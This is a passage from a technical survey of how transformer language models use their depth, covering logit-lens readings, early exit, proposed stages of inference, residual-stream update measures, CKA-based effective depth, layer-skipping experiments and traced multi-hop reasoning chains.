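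These figures also rely on hindsight, because Gupta and colleagues used the final prediction to find where it first appeared. That prediction is not yet available when a model could stop early. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, a rule that always accepted the top token would keep some correct predictions of "the", but most of the tokens it accepted would differ from the full model's final prediction. A usable rule needs some sign that the prediction has settled, such as a high probability for the top token.

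Checking also takes computation. Llama 3 8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, so applying $W_U$ once takes about 525 million multiplications. One of its layers takes about 218 million, not counting the comparisons between positions in attention. Each check therefore takes as much computation as about 2.4 layers, and checking after every layer would use more than it saved. Suppose the model checks only after layer 16 and 40% of tokens exit there. It skips 20% of its layer computation, but the total saving is only about 14%, because the other 60% need $W_U$ applied twice.

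Early exit also leaves tokens without states at the layers they skip. When a later token reaches layer 25, its attention needs the states that earlier tokens had at that layer, but a token that exited at layer 16 has none. The system must either fill in the missing states, for example by copying the token's last state upwards, or run the skipped layers after all.

LayerSkip, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, trains a model for early exit. It skips layers at random during training, more often towards the top of the stack, much like stochastic depth. It also applies the ordinary output step at intermediate layers and penalises errors there, which pushes the states into a form that the logit lens can decode. When generating text, the model drafts several tokens with its early layers, then runs the remaining layers to check them all together. Accepted tokens still pass through the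 whole stack, and the time saving comes from checking several at once. A model trained this way may produce readable answers at much earlier layers than an ordinary model of the same depth, so its exit layers do not show how ordinary models use their layers.

### Four proposed stages

Readable predictions are one of several signs that layers at different depths do different kinds of work. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combines such signs to propose four stages of inference. The 2025 version of the paper covers 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2), none larger than 6.9 billion parameters.

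They began by deleting single layers and swapping neighbouring ones, measuring the results most closely in GPT-2 and Pythia. In every model they tested, deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic and left the model with a very uncertain prediction. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, although GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. When they changed layers away from the ends, the models kept 72–95% of their top predictions. At the low end of that range, a single deletion or swap altered more than a quarter of the predictions, so the middle layers are robust mainly by comparison with the first.

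Swapping adjacent layers did less harm than deleting a layer. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some layers can run in either order, though that does not make them independent, as the example of the doubling and quadrupling layers showed. They propose the following four stages of inference.

**Detokenization.** Early layers combine tokens into words and names. Attention in these layers concentrates on nearby tokens and becomes less local with depth. Lad and colleagues looked for heads that assemble long words from pieces by comparing 16-token sequences whose last four tokens form one word, such as "circumnavigate", with sequences whose last four do not. In Pythia-2.8B, one head in layer 2 moved information from the earlier pieces of the word to the last, attending most strongly to the first piece. They regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, which explains why later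 layers fail without it.

In the next stage, **feature engineering**, layers build representations of meaning without yet turning them into a prediction. As evidence, Lad and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. The effect is modest, since even the best layers of the five plotted models stayed below about 65%, and guessing gives 50%. In the same layers, the logit lens gave very uncertain predictions.

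**Prediction ensembling.** From about the model's midpoint, the logit lens's predictions become more certain and move closer to the final one. Lad and colleagues connect this with prediction neurons, which they identified from the MLP weights. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector $w$ to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. The product $W_U w$ gives its direct effect on every token's logit. For a prediction neuron, this effect is close to zero for most tokens and strongly positive for a few. Prediction neurons start to appear around the midpoint and become more common over the following layers. Lad and colleagues suggest that many of them jointly promote the same plausible tokens.

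**Residual sharpening.** Near the end of the model, suppression neurons, which strongly lower the logits of a few tokens, outnumber prediction neurons. MLP outputs also grow, peaking in the final layers of all 16 models. To test whether these layers sharpen the prediction, Lad and colleagues repeated each layer once in blocks of five. Repeating layers in the second half consistently made the final prediction more certain. Repeating those at 80–90% of the depth also improved some benchmark scores.

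Greater certainty does not necessarily make a prediction better, and the last stage may do more than increase certainty. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi et al., 2025) found that on MMLU the upper layers adjust a model's confidence after the model has settled on an answer. The conference version of Lad et al.'s paper, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, renames the fourth stage "residual calibration" and presents the whole scheme as a hypothesis.

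The boundary between the second and third stages is the least certain, because much of the evidence for it comes from the logit lens. Lombardo and colleagues' comparison shows that this lens misses a great deal in early and middle layers, so some of the apparent shift towards prediction at the midpoint may be a change of coordinates. The count of prediction neurons has a similar limitation, since it excludes neurons that promote a token in coordinates the output step does not use.

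The outputs of exchanged layers give better evidence for a change near the midpoint. In Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL, Lad and colleagues compared each exchanged component's output with its usual output and with that of the component it replaced. In the first half of each model, an MLP that ran one place early produced an output closer to its neighbour's usual output than to its own, so the outputs of these MLPs evidently depend heavily on the state they receive. In the second half, exchanged MLPs mostly produced their usual outputs, which had little in common with those of their neighbours.

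This fits the idea that later MLPs work fairly independently of the layer immediately before them. The results for attention were less consistent. In the second half of Pythia-1.4B, attention became more sensitive to its position among the layers, while in GPT-2 XL, attention in neighbouring layers became more interchangeable.

### Other ways to divide the stack

Queipo-de Llano and colleagues (2025) proposed three phases, based on how much information passes between tokens and how compressed their representations are. Early layers mix information broadly across the text. In the middle layers, much of the attention goes to the first token, which reduces mixing, and the representations are compressed into fewer directions. The last layers refine individual tokens for prediction.

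Lombardo and colleagues also found three phases, but derived them from the tuned lenses of their eight models. They found the directions in the residual stream that each lens's correction, $A_l - I$, alters most, then measured how similar these directions were from one layer to the next. Similarity rose over the first part of the network, stayed roughly level, and fell towards the end. On average, the three phases occupied 20%, 59% and 21% of the layers.

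Under the proposed interpretation, the model writes several candidate tokens into the stream in the first phase and gradually raises one above the others in the second. In the third, it rewrites that token in the coordinates that the output step uses, with updates up to ten times as large as before. Most of the extra layers in deeper models belong to the second phase, which grew by about nine layers for every ten added in Qwen2.5 and about six in OLMo 2.

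The division into three phases is partly due to the method. Lombardo and colleagues' procedure searches for one breakpoint in each half of the network, so it would return three phases for almost any smooth curve. A single-peaked curve fits their data well, which supports a rise, a plateau and a fall, but not sharp boundaries between them. The method also tracks the directions that a lens corrects most, which may not be the ones that carry the prediction.

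| Region | Lad and colleagues | Lombardo and colleagues | Queipo-de Llano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Assemble words from tokens | Write candidate tokens | Mix information broadly |
| Up to about the midpoint | Build features | Raise one candidate above the rest | Work on compressed representations |
| After the midpoint | Combine evidence for likely tokens | Same phase continues | Same phase continues |
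| Last layers | Suppress unlikely tokens, adjust confidence | Rewrite the winner for output | Refine individual tokens |

All three schemes separate the first and last layers from a long middle, and all give the last layers some role in preparing the output. They disagree about the middle. Lad and colleagues see a change of function halfway through, while Lombardo and colleagues find a plateau. Queipo-de Llano and colleagues describe compression in the middle, but Lombardo and colleagues found that the number of directions in use rose during the first phase and then mostly held steady. Both findings could be right, because the compression comes largely from the first token in the text, whose state vector grows so long that it dominates the measurement.

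The boundaries within each scheme are also blurred. Lad and colleagues note that several stages may share one layer and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. In Lombardo and colleagues' models, the middle phase's share of the layers had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. A typical 40-layer model would have about 24 layers in that phase, but 19 or 29 would not be unusual.

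### From stages to sequential steps

If the stages are real, they suggest some serial order. A model can hardly represent the meaning of "circumnavigate" until it has put the pieces of the word together, and it needs some of that meaning to predict what comes next. But the order of the stages alone does not show that later ones use the results of earlier ones. The layers of the four-digit network are completely independent, yet they could also look like four stages because each writes a different digit at a different depth.

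Even if each stage depends on the one before, the layers within a stage may also not depend on one another. For example, a hypothetical 32-layer model might have four successive stages of 2, 14, 12 and 4 layers. Its serial depth is 4 if the layers in each stage use only the output of earlier stages, but 32 if every layer also needs the previous layer's result. Probing, neuron counts and lens readings could give much the same results in both cases. Lombardo and colleagues say that their evidence is correlational and suggest interventions as the next step.

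Gupta and colleagues carried out one such intervention. They ran models on a sentiment task, where the answer is "positive" or "negative", and on MMLU questions, where it is A, B, C or D. According to the tuned lens, the valid options rise to the top of the ranking in the first half of the network, and the second half selects one of them. To test this, they took the state at the answer position of a sentiment prompt and inserted it at the same layer and position while the model answered an MMLU question.

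When they did this in Pythia-6.9B's early layers, the model still answered with a letter. The later layers could evidently retrieve the right set of options from the MMLU question, whose other tokens were unchanged. When they did it in layers after a transition partway through the model, the model answered "positive" or "negative" instead. In three of the four models, this transition was close to where the tuned lens had placed it. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where the lens kept ranking "neutral" among the top answers to the sentiment task even though it was not an option.

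The experiment shows that layers above the transition rely on a set of options that earlier layers put in place, rather than retrieving it again. But Gupta and colleagues recorded only which set the answer came from, so the model could already have selected a particular option by the time of the transition.

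## How much each layer changes the residual stream

Gupta and colleagues changed the model's state to find out where it settles on a set of possible answers. A simpler method is to run the model normally and measure how much each layer changes the residual stream. Later layers often change it only slightly, and several claims that models underuse their depth start from this observation.

### The size and direction of an update

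Two numbers describe a layer's update $u_l$ in relation to the stream $h_l$ that enters the layer:

$$r_l = \frac{\|u_l\|}{\|h_l\|}, \qquad c_l = \frac{u_l \cdot h_l}{\|u_l\|\,\|h_l\|}.$$

Two measurements describe a layer's update to the residual stream. The first is the update's size relative to the stream, and the second is the cosine of the angle between them. Csordás and colleagues interpret a cosine near zero as a sign that the layer is writing something new, a negative cosine as erasing what is already there, and a positive cosine as strengthening it. If the stream is (10, 0), an update of (0, 3) writes something new, (−3, 0) erases and (3, 0) strengthens. All three have a relative size of 0.3.

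Later sublayers read a rescaled copy of the stream, so an update that points exactly along the stream doesn't change their input, but it does lengthen the stream, which makes later updates have less effect. Their input changes only when the stream turns, and the angle depends much more on the update's size than on the sign of its cosine with the stream. An update with a relative size of 0.3 turns the stream by 17.5° at a cosine of −0.3, 16.7° at zero and 14.7° at +0.3.

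### A change near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues measured both quantities in Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems. The relative size stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network and dropped sharply near the middle, most of all for attention. It rose again in the last few layers.

The cosine changed at about the same place. It was close to zero in the first layer, which they think mainly gathers context from nearby tokens. After a short, mostly positive stretch, it stayed mostly negative until around the middle, where it abruptly turned positive. They took this as a first sign that the early layers build up information while the later ones refine a prediction, and tested the idea by skipping layers.

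Llama 3.1 8B and 405B gave similar results. In the Qwen 3 models, the cosine followed much the same pattern, but the relative size of the later layers' contributions fell less. The exception was Qwen 3 32B, whose early layers contributed less than its late ones. The cosine can therefore change sign without a drop in the relative size of the contributions.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* repeats the measurements on prompts about family relationships, using models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families. In most models, updates became smaller in later layers and pointed increasingly in the direction of the stream. In Phi-1, the cosine between the updates and the stream appeared to decrease with depth instead.

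*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* defines a model's effective depth as the layer where the average cosine goes from negative to positive. For Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, this gives 47 of 64 layers. The paper also tries two definitions based on the logit lens. The first is the layer where the KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, which gives 58. The second is the layer where the lens's top five tokens first overlap sufficiently with the model's, which gives 60. The lens measures can be unstable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the KL version gave 21 of 28 layers on HellaSwag but only 2 on GSM8K.

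Under these definitions, layers past the threshold aren't necessarily idle or independent of one another. In the network that computes the square root of 2, each update depends on the previous one, even though the first four are 50%, 5.6%, 0.17% and 0.00015% of the current value.

### What the cosine can hide

Csordás and colleagues give two caveats about their reading of the cosine. One is superposition, the hypothesis that models store more features than the stream has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Suppose the stream is (1, 0) and a layer adds a new, unrelated feature with direction (0.6, 0.8). The cosine is 0.6, which makes it look as if the layer strengthened a feature already in the stream.

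The cosine can also be misleading when one update does several things at once. If the stream is (4, 4) and the update is (−2, 2), the layer has halved one feature and increased the other by half, but the cosine is zero, as if the layer had only written something new.

Patrawala and colleagues found updates of this mixed kind in real models. They studied pairs of neighbouring layers in which the second tends to oppose the first, and estimated how the second layer responds to small changes in its input along different directions. They then selected the fifty directions in which the first layer's update was strongest, which together made up at least 15% of its variance. The responses clustered around −1, where the second layer cancels what the first wrote, and around +0.5, where it adds half as much again. In pairs without such opposition, most responses were close to zero.

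Opposition between neighbouring updates could account for part of the apparent erasing in the first half of a network, but probably not much. If one update has a relative size of 0.3, and the next has a cosine of −0.2 with it and is at right angles to the rest of the stream, the second update's cosine with the whole stream is only about −0.06.

A further problem is that the states of different tokens tend to cluster around a shared direction. Csordás and colleagues give this as the reason that the cosine between the stream before and after a layer is often close to 1. A large shared component can also dominate the cosine between update and stream. Suppose the stream is (10, 1), where the first coordinate is nearly the same for every token and only the second carries information. An update of (1, −1) erases that information, yet its cosine with the stream is +0.63.

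It is also hard to say when a cosine is large. Two random vectors with 4,096 coordinates have an average cosine of zero and a standard deviation of 1/64, so −0.2 would be almost 13 standard deviations from the mean. Patrawala and colleagues also compared the cosine with those between outputs drawn independently from the two layers' real outputs. Real outputs tend to point in certain directions, and against this baseline a typical correction was only about 3 standard deviations from the mean.

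### One number for the whole stack

Gahtan and colleagues use the term effective depth for a different quantity, $D_{\text{eff}}$, which summarises how similar the residual stream is at all pairs of layers. They ran 10,000 passages of educational web text through each model and averaged the stream over the tokens of each passage. Number the layers from 1 to L, and let $H_l$ be the table of states after layer $l$, with one row per passage. The similarity between two layers is their CKA,

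$$\text{CKA}(H_l, H_m) = \frac{\|H_m^\top H_l\|_F^2}{\|H_l^\top H_l\|_F\,\|H_m^\top H_m\|_F},$$

after subtracting each column's average. The symbol $\|\cdot\|_F$ stands for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0 for unrelated states to 1 when one table is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other.

They average the CKA over all pairs of layers that are k apart, call the result $\varrho(k)$, and define

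$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{L + 2\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}(L-k)\,\varrho(k)}.$$

The formula comes from statistics, where it estimates how many independent measurements a series of correlated ones is worth. Here it has a simpler reading. There are L − k pairs of layers k apart, so multiplying by L − k undoes the averaging within each distance and gives

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{m=1}^{L} \text{CKA}(H_l, H_m)},$$

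which is 1 divided by the average similarity over all pairs, with each layer's similarity to itself included. If all the states are unrelated, $D_{\text{eff}}$ equals L. If they are all the same, it is 1. A score of 1.15 means an average similarity of 0.87.

### The score of a network with unrelated updates

The states in a residual stream are running totals, so they resemble one another even if the updates that the layers add do not. A score of 1.15 for a 32-layer model therefore does not necessarily mean that the model makes almost no use of its depth.

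Suppose every layer adds an update of the same typical size, varying in the same way across passages, and that no update has any correlation with another. Write Σ for the covariance matrix of one update. The state after layer $l$ is the sum of $l$ updates, so its covariance is $l\Sigma$. For a later layer $m$ it is $m\Sigma$. The two states have the first $l$ updates in common, so the covariance between them is $l\Sigma$, and

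$$\text{CKA}(H_l, H_m) = \frac{l^2\|\Sigma\|_F^2}{l\|\Sigma\|_F \cdot m\|\Sigma\|_F} = \frac{l}{m} \qquad (l < m).$$

With two layers, the four similarities are 1, 1, ½ and ½. They add up to 3, so $D_{\text{eff}}$ = 4/3. With L layers, the similarities of layer $m$ to all the earlier ones add up to $(m-1)/2$. Counting each pair twice and adding the L self-similarities gives a total of L(L + 1)/2, and therefore

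$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2L}{L+1}.$$

The score is 1.94 for 32 layers and 1.98 for 80, and it never reaches 2 at any depth. As a share of L, the number of layers, it falls from 67% with two layers to 2.5% with 80, even though every layer in these networks adds something unrelated to what the other layers add.

Gahtan and colleagues treat this value as a reference point because real states can be more or less similar than the formula implies. The value also depends on the updates varying in the same directions. If each layer writes to its own part of the stream, as in the four-digit network, the similarity becomes $\sqrt{l/m}$ instead of $l/m$. The score for 32 layers is then 1.46, a quarter below the reference, even though the updates are still completely unrelated.

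### Sixteen models

Fifteen of the sixteen models that Gahtan and colleagues tested scored below the reference. The models with 7 billion parameters or more had 32 to 64 layers and scored between 1.15 and 2.30. These are some of the results:

| Model | Layers | $D_{\text{eff}}$ | Reference | Distance below reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 1.23 | 1.71 | 28% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 1.15 | 1.94 | 41% |
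| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.47 | 1.94 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1.54 | 1.94 | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 1.34 | 1.97 | 32% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 2.30 | 1.96 | 18% above |

Pythia-70M and Qwen3.5-27B are close together relative to the reference, although Pythia-70M looks by far the most efficient relative to L, at 20% compared with 2% for Qwen3.5-27B.

To find out what causes the gap, Gahtan and colleagues calculated references that match each model more closely. Every model remained 17–77% below the references that used the updates' real sizes and included the initial state that the stream carries through all layers. When they also included the measured similarity between updates, every model was 3–89% above the reference. The low scores therefore come largely from layers whose updates resemble one another. In six models where they measured this similarity directly, neighbouring updates had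 a CKA of 0.60 to 0.85, so the layers of these models, unlike those of the four-digit network, do not write to separate parts of the stream.

The size of the gap depends on how one averages over tokens. In many models the state vector at the first position is extremely long, about 310 times the usual length in Llama-3.1-8B. When only the second token was used, Llama's gap grew from 24% to 41%, and Gemma-3-12B went from 18% above the reference to 42% below. All sixteen models were below the reference when every token's vector was scaled to the same length before averaging, and also when the direction in which the states varied most was removed. The finding that models fall below the reference is therefore fairly robust, but their ranking changes with the method.

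Untrained models score in the same range as trained ones, so most of the score evidently comes from the architecture and weight initialization. Training raises the score from about 1.1 to 1.5 in Llama-3.1-8B but lowers it from 1.5 to 1.1 in Qwen3.5-4B. Training has no consistent effect on the gap either. The gap stayed near 40% in OLMo-2 models up to 5 trillion tokens but shrank from 44% to 26% in Pythia-1.4B.

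In another experiment, Gahtan and colleagues trained 12-layer networks to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, multiplying the residual stream by a constant less than 1 before adding each sublayer's output. The score stayed at about 1.1 with a constant of 0.75 and rose to 3.2 with 0.25. But the network with the higher score learned little more than how often each character occurs, so a higher score is not necessarily better.

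### Why a low score does not mean unused layers

Gahtan and colleagues reject the conclusion that trained models waste most of their depth. A residual stream produces a ratio of 3–5% of L when every layer contributes something different, so the ratio cannot be evidence that layers go unused. They interpret the remaining gap as a sign of correlated updates, which may still be useful.

Changes in $D_{\text{eff}}$ are also a poor guide to which layers can be removed from a model. When layers were skipped in order of how much removing each one's states changed $D_{\text{eff}}$, skipping two layers of Llama-3.1-8B raised perplexity from 4.6 to 662. Skipping two layers chosen by Block Influence, the pruning score used by Men and colleagues, raised it only to 5.8.

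CKA can also miss important changes, because it is unaffected by rotations and reflections. In the earlier example, the last layer swaps the coordinates for "Paris" and "Rome". This changes the model's answer, but the CKA between the states before and after the swap is 1.

$D_{\text{eff}}$ also doesn't measure serial depth. In the pointer-following network, each layer replaces one symbol with the next. With randomly chosen arrows, the symbols at different steps are nearly unrelated, so $D_{\text{eff}}$ is close to 4. A network that instead keeps every symbol it finds, each in a separate part of the stream, takes the same four dependent steps, but its $D_{\text{eff}}$ is only about 1.3. The cosine also changes, from −0.71 to zero, because the second network never erases anything.

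A measure of depth use is hard to interpret without knowing its value in a network that uses every layer. Other measures built on CKA have the same problem. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares pairs of artificial models filled with random numbers and takes the highest similarity between any layer of one and any layer of the other. This maximum rises with the number of layers, even though the models are unrelated.

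The same check is useful for relative size. If a stream starts empty and every layer adds an unrelated update of equal size, the update of layer $l$ is $1/\sqrt{l}$ of the resulting state. Averaged over all layers, this gives a reference for the average relative sizes that Gahtan and colleagues measured:

| Model | Layers | Measured average | Equal, unrelated updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
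| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Layers in deeper models make smaller relative changes on average, but the decrease is mostly about what one would expect from adding more terms to a sum. Only Qwen3.5-27B falls clearly below the reference. The growing length of the stream cannot explain the sharp drop in the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, because with equal, unrelated updates, relative size would fall by only about 1% from layer 40 to layer 41.

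## Whether later layers build on earlier ones

Relative size and cosine describe what a layer adds to the residual stream, but not which earlier layers that update depends on. An update's size doesn't show whether it depends on the layer before it or only on the question. To find out which layers rely on which, Csordás and colleagues removed layers from Llama 3.1 70B one at a time and recorded how every later update changed. Of the measurements made on full-size models, this comes closest to a test of serial depth.

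### Skipping a layer and measuring the rest

They compare a normal run with one that skips layer $s$ and lets all the layers above respond. If $u_l$ is the normal update of a later layer and $\bar{u}_l$ its update after the skip, the effect of $s$ on $l$ is

$$\frac{\|u_l - \bar{u}_l\|}{\|u_l\|}.$$

A value of 0 means that layer $l$ writes exactly what it would have written without the skip, and a value of 1 means that the change is as large as the update itself. Csordás and colleagues take the maximum over all tokens of ten GSM8K problems, because a layer may depend on another only rarely. For the layer directly above the skipped one, the numerator is the size of Kim and Lim's δ. For higher layers, it also includes indirect effects, since the layers in between pass on their own changes.

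Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the updates made by later layers a great deal, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less but altered the model's predictions about as much. Late layers therefore contribute to the current prediction without relying much on one another.

The finding about late layers is the stronger of the two because the measure is a maximum. A low maximum means that no token in the ten problems showed a large effect, while a single token can produce a high one. High values in the first half may also reflect breakage in later layers.

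However, ten problems is a small sample. If one in twenty GSM8K problems made one late layer build on another's output, a random sample of ten would include no such problem about 60% of the time. GSM8K's worked solutions also write out their intermediate steps, so most tokens require little calculation within a single forward pass.

Skipping a late layer has weak effects partly because late updates are small relative to the stream, as noted earlier. Suppose all updates have equal length and are orthogonal. Removing one turns the stream by 18° when it contains ten updates, but by only 9° when it contains forty. Later layers would then react less to a late skip even if every layer were equally sensitive to its input. The later layers' independence from the skipped layer is real either way, but the two findings are not entirely separate evidence.

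In a second version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues isolate direct dependence by subtracting one layer's update from the input of each later layer separately, without letting the change spread. The effect is small for most pairs of layers but strong for a few, including some that are far apart. A chain of dependent layers can therefore span half the network but include only three layers, such as 5, 19 and 38.

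### Effects on later tokens

A layer may also compute something that the model needs several tokens later. To test this, Csordás and colleagues picked a position in the text, skipped a layer at that position and all earlier positions, and measured the effect only at later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. The pattern was the same in the 8B and 405B versions and weaker in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. They infer that the late layers refine the current prediction and do not produce results for reuse.

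Some of this decline follows from the architecture. A layer's output can reach later positions only through the attention sublayers above it. In an 80-layer model, 79 layers lie above the first, 39 above layer 40 (counting from 0), nine above layer 70, and none above the last. The effect must therefore be zero at the last layer, but the architecture does not force it to nearly vanish at the midpoint, where 39 layers remain. A fairer comparison would measure effects between layers the same distance apart, such as the effect of layer 20 on layer 30 and that of layer 60 on layer 70, because ten attention sublayers can carry the change in each case.

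Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested the same idea with a harsher intervention. They froze the states of all earlier tokens at some layer $k$, so that every layer above it used those frozen states, while the current token continued through the stack as usual. Three 32-layer models answered questions about capital cities as well as normal when the freeze began about halfway up. On SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given paragraph, the freeze did no harm from layer 20 in Llama-2-7B, layer 25 in Yi-6B and layer 30 in Mistral 7B. Models of the same depth therefore differ in how much of the upper stack matters to later tokens.

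In another experiment, researchers swapped states between prompts. When they replaced the state for "Italy" with the one for "France" in the lower layers, the model gave Paris as the capital. When they made the same swap in the top third of the layers, it still answered Rome, so by then the model had already retrieved the information needed for the answer from that token.

The results for arithmetic were different. Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, added single digits as accurately as usual when Ben-Artzy and Schwartz froze the states of earlier tokens halfway up the stack, but its accuracy fell to chance when they removed attention from the upper layers. The last token evidently still collects information in those layers, although the states it reads were complete by the middle of the stack.

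Qwen 3 32B departs from the pattern in another way. Its early layers seem to make little use of one another's results from previous tokens. Information from across the text comes together only around layer 40 of 64, mostly in a single layer. So not every model divides into a sequential first half and an independent second half.

A weak effect on later tokens also doesn't rule out a long chain of steps at the current token. The pointer network carries out all four of its steps at the last token of the prompt, so they would have no effect on later tokens by the time it produced its answer.

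### Erasing a token's state

If a model solves a problem in steps, it should need the numbers for later steps at later layers. Csordás and colleagues checked this by replacing one token's state at one layer with an average over GSM8K texts and measuring the change in the predicted answer.

On an arithmetic question in Llama 3.1 8B, every number mattered until about the middle of the network, and the numbers for later steps mattered no deeper into the network than the others. The results for a two-hop question were less clear, but the second half of the network again showed little effect. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same results. The Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, but no more for later steps than for earlier ones. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the models do not compose intermediate results.

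The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. A model can add 3 + 8 + 5 + 9 by adding 3 to 8 and 5 to 9 at the same time, so it doesn't have to read the last number last. More importantly, erasure finds the last layer at which the model reads a token, which may come well before it finishes using the information. The final position might copy all four numbers by layer 16 and then add them one after another in later layers. Erasing the numbers at their original positions would give the same result whether the model added them this way or in parallel.

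The skipping experiment partly closes this gap. If the model carried out a chain of additions at the final position, the late updates would depend on one another, and in the ten GSM8K problems they hardly did. But those problems may not require the same kind of calculation as the question used for erasure.

### Matching the layers of two models

The fourth experiment asks what a deeper model does with its extra layers. Csordás and colleagues took two models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters and 28 and 48 layers. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map $f_{lm}$ to predict the state at layer $l$ of the larger model from the state at layer $m$ of the smaller one, and measured the relative error

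$$\frac{\|h_l^{14B} - f_{lm}(h_m^{1.5B})\|}{\|h_l^{14B}\|}.$$

The 1,344 maps took about 80 GPU-days to train. The error was lowest between layers at similar relative depths, so a layer a third of the way up one model matched best with a layer about a third of the way up the other. Csordás and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers, in smaller steps.

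But the two models also use the same tokens, so their first states represent the same inputs, and they predict the same kind of text, so their last states represent similar outputs. If each model's states change gradually from first to last, the two models' layers will match by relative depth, whatever else those layers compute.

The best match between two models can be at equal relative depth even when half of the large model's state is new. Let $a$ be the input and $b$ the output, two unrelated signals of equal variance that occupy the same coordinates, so that a linear map cannot separate them. At relative depth $x$, the small model's state is $(1-x)a + xb$. At relative depth $y$, the large model's state is $(1-y)a + yb + c$, where $c$ is something the small model never computes. If $y = 1/2$ and $c$ has as much variance as the rest of the state, a linear map from the small model's state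 at $x = 1/2$ leaves 50% of the large model's variance unexplained, while a map from $x = 1/4$ leaves 60%.

The position of the lowest error therefore provides little evidence about new computation, and the size of that error would provide more. Even a perfect match would not determine serial depth, because the two models' states could correspond even if the layers within each model did not depend on one another.

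Csordás and colleagues mapped only this pair of models. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, found the same diagonal in every pairing of 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each of 2,048 web texts, they recorded which ten other texts had the most similar states at each layer, a comparison that requires no trained maps. For one text about ice climbing, seven of the ten were the same at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. At layer 30 of the Llama model, all ten were different, and six of those were also among the ten at layer 40 of Gemma.

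The matching layers are at different relative depths, since Llama's layer 10 of 32 is 31% of the way up and Gemma's layer 20 of 42 is 48%. The match still suggests that the models' similarity isn't limited to their first and last layers. Many of the texts selected in both models at the earlier depth ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Neither Llama's layer 30 nor Gemma's layer 40 seems to have relied on this feature. Independently trained models appear to pass through similar states in a similar order. This supports the idea of a stretched computation, but doesn't show how many of its steps have to happen in sequence.

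### A chain from Dallas to Austin

Despite these signs of independence, researchers have traced several cases in which later steps build on earlier ones. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They built a substitute model that replaces the MLP neurons with 30 million features, units that often respond to one recognisable concept. In this substitute, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote the answer, Austin.

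They then intervened in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital mostly unchanged. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". The step that produces the capital evidently uses whichever state an earlier step supplied.

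Such a chain sets a lower bound on serial depth. The model can recall that Austin is the capital of Texas only after an earlier step has recalled that Dallas is in Texas, so if the MLPs recall both facts, at least two layers must work in sequence. The true number may be higher, because recalling one fact may take several layers in sequence.

The bound applies only to prompts where someone has traced the chain. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they present come from that quarter. Even in the Dallas example, a shortcut linked Dallas directly to Austin, alongside the chain that went through Texas.

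They also found a chain that runs across tokens. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" became active on the line break, before the second line began. Changing these features at the line break changed the last word of the second line, while changing them at other positions had no effect. If Claude resembles Llama in this respect, it must form such plans in layers low enough for the computation at later tokens to use them.

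### Where the two hops happen

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (*Hopping Too Late*, 2024) looked for the same kind of chain across many questions in six open models. Their prompts resemble "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity, John Lennon, connects the two facts. They removed questions that a model could answer without the song title or without the word "performer", because the model might be guessing or using a shortcut.

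To read the hidden states, they used Patchscopes, a method that copies a state into a placeholder in another prompt and lets the model describe what it finds there. If the state for "Imagine" yields a description of John Lennon, it contains the bridge entity. They also blocked attention from the song title to the last token, seven layers at a time, to see where this changed the answer. For questions that the models answered correctly, the average layers were:

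| Model | Layers | Bridge entity readable at the title | Information reaches the last token | Final answer readable at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 12.8 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 15.5 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 13.5 |

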